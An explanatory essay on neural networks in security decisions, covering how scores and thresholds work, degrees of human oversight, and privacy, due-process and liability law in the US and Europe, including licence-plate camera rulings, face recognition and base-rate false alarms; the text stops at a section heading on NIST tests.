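# Delegating Security Decisions to Neural Networks: Due Process, Privacy and Liability

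## Where neural networks make security decisions

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a record of network traffic, into a score or a label. Police forces, border agencies, armed forces and companies use them to help decide whom to search or arrest, whom to refuse entry, which user to lock out of a computer system and what to attack. People used to make nearly all of these decisions, and the law still mostly assumes that a person weighed the evidence and can give reasons, and that a court can question that person or order them to pay.

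### How a network turns examples into a score

A company could use a neural network to protect its computers by scoring each login. An engineer describes each login with three numbers: the failed password attempts just before it, the gigabytes of data the user then sent out of the building, and a 1 if it happened at night (0 if by day). The simplest network, a single artificial "neuron", multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum *s* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 and the constant is −3, a night-time login with four failed attempts and two gigabytes sent gives *s* = 2 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 3 = 1, and so a score of 0.73.

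Suppose the engineer knows that this login was an attack, so the correct score was 1. The training procedure raises each weight slightly, in proportion to the shortfall of 0.27 and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become roughly 0.61, 0.85 and 0.43, the constant rises to about −2.97, and the same login scores 0.83. Harmless logins lower the weights. After many thousands of labelled examples, the weights settle at values that separate attacks from harmless logins about as well as this formula can.

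Practical networks have many layers of such neurons, with millions of weights or more, and training them is usually called "deep learning". The principle is the same, but the arithmetic in the middle layers can't readily be translated into reasons. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021), a briefing for American courts, traces many of the pending legal disputes about fair procedure to this "black box".

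Nobody in this process established that a new login is an attack. The score measures how closely the login resembles the examples that somebody labelled "attack", and an engineer who labelled them differently would get a different score for the same event. Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, likewise write that machine learning is mostly statistics and that people select and define the data on which it runs. The network's only inputs are its three numbers, whereas a person investigating the login would telephone the user. An administrator who came back from holiday, forgot her password and copied a backup at midnight therefore gets the same 0.83 as a thief.

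A score of 0.83 also doesn't mean an 83% chance of an attack, since that chance depends on how rare attacks are among all logins. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm.

Some security systems learn only what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it, which lets them catch attacks nobody has seen before. Dilek, Çakır and Aydın (2015) write in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Combating Cyber Crimes* that normal behaviour changes easily, so these systems may raise many alarms over unusual but authorised conduct. They add that a system that can intervene will try to stop or alter that conduct.

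### The main uses

Intrusion detection is the oldest use covered here. Zamani and Movahedi (2013), in *Machine Learning Techniques*, define it as software that monitors a computer or a network of computers for malicious activity. In digital forensics, the examination of seized phones, disks and accounts, neural networks help investigators find relevant files or notice that some are missing. In a doctoral thesis, Solanke considered a scenario in which suspects had deleted some of their e-mails, and used a neural network to learn the pattern of their correspondence and predict where messages were missing.

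Face search compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database and returns a list of possible matches. Border and visa agencies use risk scores to decide which travellers and applicants to check more closely. Baker and Hobart report that agencies also use AI to work out travel patterns and populate watch lists, so a score from one checkpoint can affect a person at the next. In weapons targeting, a network picks out possible targets from images or signals, and either a person or the weapon itself acts on the result.

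Some scores in these fields come from checklists or simple formulas rather than neural networks. Baker and Hobart give this caveat about the risk assessments that some American courts use for bail and sentencing. A person wrongly flagged by a checklist has much the same grievance as one wrongly flagged by a network, though a checklist's flaws are easier to show to a judge.

Much of the appeal of neural networks comes from the volume of data to be examined. Irons and Lallie (2014), in *Digital Forensics to Intelligent Forensics*, collected estimates that seized devices waited 6 to 12 months for examination in 2004 and 18 to 24 months by 2010. The FBI carried out 4,634 forensic examinations in 2007 and 7,629 in 2011, while the data in an average examination roughly doubled. A week of firewall records from one organisation can exceed 150 million entries, too many for any team of people to read.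 Irons and Lallie also blame the forensic backlog on a shortage of investigators, so software was not the only possible remedy.

### Four degrees of delegation

Baker and colleagues ask whether an AI system informs, augments or supplants a human decision. A slightly finer scale is useful for security decisions, because the outcome depends heavily on what happens when the person at the screen does nothing.

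Suppose a woman lands at an airport on a one-way ticket for her fifth visit in a year. The border agency's network gives her a score of 0.87, above the agency's threshold of 0.80.

1. The machine informs. The officer at the desk sees the 0.87 next to her passport, her ticket and her answers, and the screen proposes nothing. She explains that her father is in hospital here. The officer believes her and waves her through.
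2. The machine recommends. The screen now reads "refer for questioning", and the officer has to accept or decline. She goes to the interview room only if the officer accepts. (Declining may well require a typed justification. Accepting seldom does.)
3. The machine acts unless a person objects. The system itself orders her into the interview room and alerts a supervisor, who has two minutes to cancel the order. If the supervisor is at lunch, she goes to the interview room.
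4. The machine acts alone. The automatic gate stays shut and the system cancels her permission to travel. A person looks at the case if she complains, and perhaps not even then.

Military writers use roughly equivalent terms, with a human "in the loop" for the first two, "on the loop" for the third and "out of the loop" for the last.

All four versions use the same network, threshold and score, but they differ in how much human effort it takes to stop her and how much it takes to let her go. The sharpest change comes between the second degree and the third, where the default changes. If an official ignores the screen, she remains free at the second degree but stays in the interview room at the third.

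A system may operate at a different degree from the one its agency describes. If an officer has ten seconds per passenger and a manager who asks about every declined recommendation, a system that officially only recommends may act alone in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. One system can also work at several degrees at once. For example, if passengers who score below 0.10 walk through an automatic gate without meeting an officer, the machine has acted alone in deciding that nobody needs to check them. Passengers rarely object to being cleared this way, but a real threat with an ordinary-looking record can get in, and a rule that a human must review every alarm doesn't prevent this because no alarm is raised.

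The more control a person keeps at the moment of use, the less the operator gains from the machine's speed and its ability to find patterns in data. Baker and colleagues call this the "centaur's dilemma", after the Pentagon's image of human and machine as one creature. It is a reason not to keep every system at the first degree. The loss is small at passport control, where a traveller can wait two minutes for an officer. But an attack on a computer network may spread through the building in that time, so there is a real case for software that blocks suspicious connections at the fourth degree. An administrator can also usually restore a blocked connection, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone.

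### Due process, privacy and liability

Due process is the fair procedure that the state owes a person before or after it takes away liberty, property or a right. Its chief parts are notice, reasons and a hearing. For the woman at the airport it would mean that an official tells her that the agency has refused her entry, explains why in terms she can answer, and listens when she produces the letter from her father's hospital. "The computer gave you 0.87" is notice of a sort. It is hardly a reason, because she cannot dispute it without knowing what went into it. (How much of this procedure a foreign visitor can actually demand at a border is another matter, and varies from country to country.)

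Privacy is a person's claim to limit who collects information about her, who combines it and what they do with it. The claim arises before the network raises any alarm, because the agency needed the passenger's ticket and earlier trips to score her. It also needed the same details about everyone else on the flight, nearly all of whom it had no reason to suspect. Greater accuracy does not remove this concern, since a more accurate network may need even more data about everyone.

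Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. If the alarm was false and she missed her father's last day, liability could fall on the officer who pressed "accept", the agency that chose the threshold (the deployer), the vendor that built the network, or perhaps whoever supplied a wrong travel record. Each can blame another. At the fourth degree there is no officer to blame, but it is still unclear who should pay.

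In practice, meeting the requirements of due process, privacy or liability does not guarantee meeting the others. An agency can give a person an exemplary hearing about data it had no right to hold, or fully respect her privacy and still leave her to bear the financial loss. These requirements also bind different parties. In the United States, constitutional due process restrains the government, so an employee whose company's software locks her out of her account generally has to rely on her contract or a statute.

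### The question as Stahl and colleagues put it

Stahl, Carroll-Mayer and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence techniques in computer security and forensics*, made one of the early attempts to treat these matters together. They were responding partly to a debate in which people who discussed the ethics and law of such technology tended not to know the engineering, engineers tended not to know the ethics or the law, and the systems' actual capabilities stayed unclear. Using neural networks as their example, they tried to connect the technical work to established arguments in ethics and law. They aimed to identify likely problems for later researchers, not to resolve them.

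The group had presented a first version at a neural-network conference in Barcelona in July 2010. The longer version appeared in the 2012 book *Computational Intelligence for Privacy and Security*, most of whose chapters came from a special session at that conference. Elizondo and his co-editors devoted much of the rest of the book to techniques, including an introduction to neural networks for intrusion detection and an overview of fuzzy logic in computer forensics.

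Dilek and colleagues repeat three questions from the 2010 version. The first is "to what extent can an artificial neural network replace human judgment", the second is how far we want technology to take over human roles, and the third is which legal precedents apply to machines. Each needs a different kind of answer. Experiments can test the first, but the second is a moral and political choice and the third is a legal question. Proof that a network beats border officers at spotting forged passports would be strong evidence on the first question but would leave the other two open.

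Stahl and colleagues assumed that neural networks and related techniques were already widely used in security and forensics. The technical papers in their bibliography describe fairly narrow tools that check whether a password is too weak, detect "zombies" (computers that an attacker has hijacked), look for odd behaviour on a seized disk, or predict which firms will face litigation over fraud. Most of these tools sort files and network traffic, and affect people only indirectly. The bibliography also includes work on the politics of face recognition, and writing by two computing pioneers, Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had raised worries about machines and human judgement decades earlier, in 1954 and 1976. Three years after Stahl's chapter, Dilek and colleagues still credited neural networks mainly with engineering strengths such as learning by example and handling noisy or incomplete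 data.

Since then the techniques have become much stronger, and agencies now use them to identify people. In *Digital, big data and computational forensics*, Geradts (2018) of the Netherlands Forensic Institute reported remarkable improvements in automated face comparison after deep learning replaced the classic methods. Baker and Hobart attribute the wider advance to several developments that came together, including better algorithms, faster chips, new sensors and much more data. They cite a 2019 count of at least 75 countries that use face recognition for policing or domestic security. Between 2011 and 2019 the FBI ran more than 390,000 face searches of federal and state databases, including collections of driving-licence photographs, so the searches covered many people who were not suspected of anything.

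A good deal of research has since addressed the first of the 2010 questions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that comparisons between algorithmic and human prediction give mixed results.

The fourth edition of the manual on scientific evidence that the Federal Judicial Center distributes to US federal judges has a new guide to artificial intelligence, by Baker and Hobart. It is close to what Stahl and colleagues wanted to connect engineers and lawyers. Baker and Hobart tell judges to ask what a system was designed for and whether anyone is now using it for something else. But they also describe the case law on AI as limited, and they doubt that precedent alone will ever be enough. Two systems may differ in their training data and in the conditions they operate in, so a court that has accepted one face-search program still has to examine the next.

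## What data the systems take in, and what privacy law allows

A camera beside a motorway photographs a passing car, and software converts its number plate into text. The operator now has one fact, which anyone standing there could have noted. Combining it with sightings of the same plate from other cameras gives the operator a record of the car's movements. A neural network or a patient analyst can use that record to infer something no camera recorded. For example, if the car is parked outside a cancer clinic every second Tuesday, the driver is probably ill or close to someone who is.

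Collecting, combining and inferring are separate intrusions, and a good reason for one isn't automatically a good reason for the next. A driver may have no objection to the photograph and a strong one to the diary. The inference about illness can hurt her even if it is wrong, because an insurer or a police officer may act on it anyway, and deleting the photographs later won't remove it from her file. (Airline bookings go through the same steps when a border agency screens passengers.)

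### Whether a scan that nobody sees invades privacy

No human sees most of the records that a security network examines. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by processing data, because it isn't sentient. On this view, a person loses privacy only when another person learns something about her. Posner added that sifting by computer keeps intelligence officers from seeing most private data.

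This argument has some merit. Spam filters scan enormous numbers of e-mails, and hardly anyone feels watched by them. Embarrassment, gossip and blackmail all require a person who knows the information. In the same year, the US Supreme Court adopted a related argument in *Illinois v. Caballes*. It held that police may lead a drug-sniffing dog round a lawfully stopped car without any suspicion of drugs, because the dog's alert discloses only contraband, which nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding.

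A network's alert shows only that a person resembles the examples somebody labelled as threats. People care about privacy partly because of what others do with their information, whether or not those others understand it. If an automatic airport gate stays shut because a woman scored 0.87, no official has learnt anything about her, but she still can't visit her father. The sorting and its consequences harm her, as they harm an employee whose account the software locks.

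A promise that nobody will look at stored data also lasts only as long as the rules on that data. Police departments buy plate-reading cameras to solve crimes. But *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Texas authorities drew criticism in 2025 for searching 83,000 of them across the country for one woman who, they claimed, had had a self-administered abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The sheriff replied that her family feared she would bleed to death and that his office was trying to get her to a hospital. Either way, drivers in those states could not have known that the cameras would be used for this purpose.

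Posner's argument is strongest when a system scans someone, finds no match and deletes the record within a second. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2008 that a license plate check doesn't interfere with a driver's rights if the software finds no match and deletes the record at once. In December 2018 it reversed itself and held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver scanned, since the police deliberately check all of them to find out whom to stop. The later view is more convincing for security systems, because the whole purpose of the scan is to decide whether to act against the person. Prompt deletion still matters a great deal, but it only reduces the intrusion and so makes it easier to justify.

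### The United States: records in somebody else's hands

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause, a justified level of suspicion. But if what they did does not legally count as a "search", the police need no justification under the Amendment, so most of the litigation is about what counts as one. Since 1967 the term has covered any official intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

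Two older rules leave a great deal of data unprotected. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the Supreme Court held that a driver can't reasonably expect privacy in movements on public roads. The other rule, the "third-party doctrine", rests on the argument that anyone who voluntarily gives information to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it on. The Court held in 1976 that a customer has no protected expectation of privacy in a bank's records of her account, and in 1979 it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. Applied strictly, the doctrine would give the police access to nearly all the data a security network might use, because banks, telephone companies and internet firms hold most of it.

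*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set a limit by holding, five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of a phone's location records was a search. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack shops had obtained, without a warrant, a log of the phone masts to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected, and it placed him near the robberies. The Court gave several reasons that also apply to many other databases. The log was detailed enough to reveal a person's family, political and religious life. The phone company kept one for everybody, so the police could reconstruct the past movements of a person nobody had thought of following. They could also do this cheaply, whereas before digital records the cost of tailing somebody for a week protected most people from it. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people don't really "share" a location log by carrying a phone,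 which modern life makes hard to avoid.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine, then to three, and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that no search had occurred, since the police had looked at only two hours of data and Chatrie had switched on Google's location service himself. The Court rejected both arguments. It held that protection doesn't require a minimum quantity of data, and that Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn the service on without explaining in the prompt how much it would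 record.

A police search is lawful if it is reasonable, which usually requires a warrant. The Court found that the police had carried out a search, but left the lower court to decide whether Chatrie's warrant was good enough. It also repeated *Carpenter*'s contrast between location logs and ordinary business records such as bank statements, so the third-party doctrine still applies to those business records.

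### The Oklahoma ruling on licence-plate cameras

Three months later a federal judge in Oklahoma applied these two decisions to plate-reading cameras. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County saw a car with Californian plates and looked it up in two databases of plate sightings, one run by Flock Safety, the leading supplier of such cameras. The software prompts users for a reason. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation", although he had not yet seen a violation and had nothing to investigate.

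*Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (Koebler, 2026) describes the deputy's body camera footage, which captured much of what followed. The deputy drove at 60 miles per hour with one hand on the wheel and the other on his laptop. He stopped the driver, Kyle, for changing lanes without signalling and told her she would get only a warning. Then he questioned her about her trip while scrolling through 30 days of sightings of the car. When she refused to let him search the car, he detained her. Officers found more than 91 pounds of methamphetamine. Prosecutors later argued that small differences between her answers and the camera records had given the deputy probable cause.

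On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. The government relied on *Knotts*, in which police had followed one vehicle with a simple radio beeper. But the Supreme Court had expressly left open in that case what would happen if "dragnet" surveillance became possible, and Hill found that plate databases come close to it. They record every passing car before anyone suspects the driver, and let an officer look up past movements whenever it is convenient. In a comparison Reason quotes at length, Hill said that a friend may well mention having seen you drive past the shop last week, but nobody expects the friend to produce a month's log of the car with photographs and offer it to police across the country.

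The ruling in *United States v. Kyle* so far binds no other court, and Hill acknowledged that nearly every court to consider the cameras had decided the other way. MacLean and Zwillinger (2026) point out in *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* that the decision rested on a month of history, more than 50 sightings and cameras in several states. A warrantless search of two days of records from one town might well be lawful. Hill also found that the deputy had unlawfully prolonged the traffic stop, so an appeal court could exclude the drugs on that ground without ruling on the cameras.

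The Oklahoma authorities had not announced by 7 October whether they would appeal, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. Flock said it expected an appeal and expected the ruling to be overturned. Appeals in similar cases are already pending in the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits, which are regional federal appeal courts. None of these covers Oklahoma, but conflicting decisions among them would make Supreme Court review more likely.

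Other judges have been slow to follow Hill. The next day, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's cameras under the state constitution. In late November, Sanders reports, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis described a plate record as a snapshot of a car at one moment on a public road, and refused to speculate about what Flock's network might become. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent federal and state cases as pointing against the cameras. Reason, which has little sympathy for the cameras, still described the challengers' record as almost uniformly unsuccessful. Reason's description is the safer account of the law in December 2026.

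The judges mostly disagree about how much scattered sightings reveal. The footage in Kyle's case shows 79 sightings in 30 days, or about 2.6 a day. Carpenter's phone company logged an average of 101 locations a day, and Google's service logged about 720. These figures give Lewis some support. But the number of sightings depends on how many cameras are beside the road and will rise as police install more, so a rule based on it could make the same search lawful one year and unlawful the next. *Chatrie* also makes it harder to argue that a small amount of data needs no protection.

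Only about 50 of the 79 sightings of Kyle's rental car fell within the few days she had it. The others presumably showed somebody else driving. An officer can learn less about a person from a plate log than from a phone log, and one who forgets this can attribute a stranger's trips to the driver.

Defenders of the cameras cite studies suggesting that they reduce car thefts, and a warrant requirement would slow the police down because a judge's approval takes time. The requirement would have less effect on live alerts about stolen cars, since Hill objected to a month of history. Searches like the deputy's would be affected much more, because no judge would have approved one based on a Californian number plate.

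### Bank records and the Border Patrol

The third-party doctrine still lets American agencies use a lot of financial data. In September 2026, *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) revealed that the US Border Patrol runs units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. They analyse people's financial activity along with other data and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers who aren't suspected of any particular crime.

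The best evidence is a government document from one drunk-driving case in Montana, in which police had stopped a man ostensibly because something obstructed his number plate. The document came from an agent in one of these units, and the defense received it before trial. *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Cushing, 2026) quotes the agent as having seen signs of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" in restricted law-enforcement databases.

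This shows that an agent used financial information to select a driver and that the local police gave a different reason for the stop. It doesn't show that a neural network made the selection, or that the agency collects everybody's bank records in bulk, as Cushing infers. American banks have to report suspicious transactions and large cash payments to the government, so the agent may have been looking at those reports. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency won't explain where the data came from.

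Congress responded to the 1976 decision on bank records with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to use a formal process, such as a subpoena, and often to notify the customer. The Act has many exceptions, including one for banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and it mainly regulates how an agency obtains a record. Once the record is lawfully in a government database, the constitutional rule does little to restrict an agency that combines it with plate sightings and infers that the driver is a drug courier. The false reason for the stop makes this worse, because a driver told only about his number plate can't challenge the inference.

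### Europe: legal basis, necessity and proportionality

European courts focus less on whether an intrusion took place than on whether the state can justify it. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Police who interfere with it need a legal basis, meaning published rules clear enough for people to foresee how officers may use the power. They must also show that the measure is necessary, which it isn't if a less intrusive method would work just as well. Finally, the measure must be proportionate, meaning its benefit is large enough to justify what it does to everyone affected.

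Suppose police want to scan 30,000 football fans to find one man wanted for a stabbing. The legal basis would be a rule setting who may go on the watch list and where officers may put the camera. If an officer who knows the man could find him just as well by standing at the turnstile, the scan isn't necessary. If the man were wanted only for an unpaid fine, scanning the whole crowd would probably be disproportionate.

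The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. The force mounted cameras on vans, and its software compared the faces of passers-by with watch lists of several hundred people. If it found no match, it deleted the face data almost immediately. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that the police had probably scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. The courts accepted that even this brief processing engaged his right to private life.

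Bridges won on the legal basis because the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. One watch-list category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could include almost anyone. He also won because the force had carried out an inadequate data-protection assessment and had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret on commercial grounds. The court thought the secrecy understandable but said it didn't excuse the police from checking.

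Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and refused to give it more weight because many other people were scanned too. This is a questionable way to assess mass surveillance. Police scan crowds because they are large, so it seems odd to count the size of the crowd as a benefit but not as part of the harm. Still, the ruling let British police use live face recognition if they wrote better rules, and national police guidance followed in 2022.

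German law gives weight to the number of innocent people affected, and in 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this to combining data and drawing inferences from it, in a case about police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police used a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, which linked previously separate databases and searched them for connections between people, places and events. Although the police already held the data lawfully, the court held that automated analysis can be a further interference with a person's rights, because it may produce new knowledge about them that nobody could have got from the separate files. Police files also include witnesses, victims and people who once reported a burglary, and a search can show any of them as somebody's "contact".

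The court held that the justification police need depends on what data the software takes in and what it may do with that data. Police can run a simple search of a few limited files for fairly ordinary purposes. They can run an open-ended search for patterns across many databases, or a search that uses self-learning software, only if there is an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The Hamburg and Hesse laws allowed nearly unlimited data and methods without requiring such a danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, with tighter limits in the meantime.

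An agency like the Border Patrol would find this ruling much harder to satisfy than American constitutional law, because it couldn't answer a complaint by showing that it had obtained each record lawfully. The drawback of the German approach is that a legislature has to decide in advance which data and methods to allow for which dangers, even though investigators sometimes don't know which connection matters until they have searched, and the software changes every few months.

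### The EU's limits on live face recognition

The European Union's AI Act, whose bans have applied since February 2025, starts from a prohibition. Police may not use live face recognition, or other live biometric identification at a distance, in places open to the public. The exceptions cover three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
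- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a person suspected of one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking. They must limit how long and where they use it, assess its effect on fundamental rights and get permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without permission but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the system's output alone. The Act doesn't itself authorise any scanning. A member state must pass a law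 to allow it, and may set stricter rules or adopt none of the exceptions.

South Wales Police's watch list of people wanted for intelligence purposes would fail these conditions. But the ban doesn't cover a passport gate, which compares one traveller's face with her own document. Police who search recorded footage face looser conditions, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The line between live and recorded footage is a little awkward, because a search of last month's recordings can reveal who attended a demonstration as well as a live scan can. The Act also directly bans building a face database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and using people's faces to deduce their political opinions or religion.

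Police in the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, have relied on a patchwork of common-law powers, data-protection and equality law, the Human Rights Act and published policies. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for face recognition and similar technologies, including how serious a crime should have to be to justify their use. Until such a statute takes effect, a force that follows *Bridges* has to set its own rules on whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It does not need a magistrate's approval, which the EU would generally require in some form.

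### Monitoring a network's own users

A company's security team has reason to monitor the company's network and far better access to it than any police force. The team can usually see which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. Encryption hides the content, so many companies route employees' web traffic through a server that decrypts it, inspects it and encrypts it again. This works because the company has installed a certificate on each employee's laptop that makes the laptop trust the server. Unless the team exempts banking and health sites, the decrypted traffic can include an employee's bank balance and messages to a doctor.

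In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for all of this processing. Consent is usually a poor one, since an employee can't easily refuse her employer. Private companies mostly rely on their "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble recognises network security as one, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. That supports keeping connection records and scanning attachments for malicious code, but gives much less support to reading private messages in case they reveal a threat.

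The European Court of Human Rights set similar limits in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed a sales engineer after recording his messages on an account meant for customers. The 45-page transcript included intimate exchanges with his fiancée and his brother. His employer had banned private use, but the national courts hadn't established whether it had told him in advance that it might read his messages. The judges found a violation of Article 8 and held that courts should ask whether the employee had notice, whether the employer looked at the content or only at the flow of messages, what reason it had, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

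American employers have more freedom. Federal wiretap law makes it a crime to intercept the content of communications, but it allows interception with consent, which companies obtain through a notice that employees accept when they log in. It also lets the provider of a communications service intercept messages when necessary to protect its rights or property. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it protects only public employees, and its protection is sometimes limited. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of an officer's text messages on a work pager. The department wanted to find out whether its monthly message limit was too low for work needs, and it excluded messages he sent off duty.

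These rules were easier to apply when monitoring meant looking for malicious code. Newer products compare each employee's behaviour with her past behaviour and with her colleagues', and may combine network records with door-badge times and personnel files to estimate who is about to steal data. The same records could show who is looking for another job, organising a union or attending a clinic. An employer with a sound legal ground for collecting the logs doesn't thereby have one for drawing these conclusions. (The AI Act forbids one variety outright: inferring employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.)

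The case of the administrator who forgot her password and copied a backup at midnight shows where the limits might fall. Her security team can justify checking the login, how much data she copied and where it went, and calling her. If she can't explain the copy, the team has grounds to open the backup, but no comparable reason to read her personal email, however high the score was.

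## Scores, thresholds and false alarms

When the administrator's midnight login sets off an alarm, her security team needs to know how often such alarms are real. That depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do, and the base rate is the share of all events that are attacks. Vendors can measure the first two in a laboratory, but the base rate depends on where the customer installs the system. If attacks there are rare enough, nearly all the alarms will be false, even from a detector that did well in the laboratory.

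### How many alarms are real

Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*. An alarm can come about in two ways. Either the event is an attack and the system detects it, which has probability *b* × *d*, or the event is harmless and the system flags it anyway, which has probability (1 − *b*) × *f*. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

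The share of alarms that are real can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A company might log 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. If its detector catches 99% of attack events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it raises about 20 real alarms and 10,000 false ones each day, so roughly 0.2% of its alarms are real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to review one day's alarms.

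The argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which uses the same volume of data for a small office with a few dozen computers. The "fallacy" is people's habit of ignoring the base rate when they judge such probabilities by intuition. With the detection rate held at 99%, the results for different false-alarm rates are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
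|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every attack but still flagged 1% of harmless events would leave that share at 0.2%. In the last row, the detection rate could fall to 70% and 58% of the alarms would still be real. Axelsson assumed that the 20 events came from two intrusions, each of which left ten records. The detector therefore has ten chances to catch each intrusion, so a company can often accept missing some records in return for fewer false alarms.

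Axelsson doubted that a security officer would keep taking alarms seriously if even half of them were false. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. Burglars had long known that it is best to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses or how many false alarms it raises. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 999,980 of the million events correctly, making it 99.998% accurate, which is higher than the 99% detector's accuracy. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a lower false-alarm rate may mean better detection or more missed attacks, and that overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. A buyer should ask for both the detection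 rate and the false-alarm rate, measured at the same threshold on the same data.

Even when threats are rare, most of a system's alerts can be correct if its false-alarm rate is low enough. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The false-alarm rate was 0.0003%, or three in a million, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. At a rate of 1%, the same crowds would have produced about 33,000 false alerts, and only about 6% of all alerts would have been correct. These figures don't measure misses, because wanted people whom the system failed to recognise generated no alert.

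### Searching for one face among millions

A face search makes one comparison for every face in the database, so even a tiny chance of error in each adds up. If the database has 10 million faces and the false-match rate is one in a million per comparison, a search produces about ten false matches on average. The chance that it produces none is about 1 in 22,000.

A typical search lists ten innocent people, and probably the culprit too if he is in the database. Suppose half of all culprits are in the database and the search always finds them. Two typical searches then produce 21 candidates, only one of whom is the culprit, so a candidate picked at random has about a 5% chance of being the right man. Enlarging the database makes it more likely to include the culprit, but it also adds innocent people who look like him.

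The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of face recognition. Patrick Grother, who works on them, gives a smaller example in *Face Recognition* (2026). A casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with photographs of 500 known cheats, which makes five million comparisons. At the same false-match rate of one in a million, it will wrongly identify about five visitors every day. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the database grows. Some newer search methods keep the number of false matches roughly constant regardless of database size, so a buyer can't assume this multiplication applies.

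Many police searches have used no threshold at all. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that investigators traditionally set the system to return a fixed number of faces, however weak the resemblance. When the person in the photograph isn't in the database, such a search is wrong every time, and only further investigation can clear the people on the list. (In the United States there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026, according to FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.)

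### What the NIST tests show

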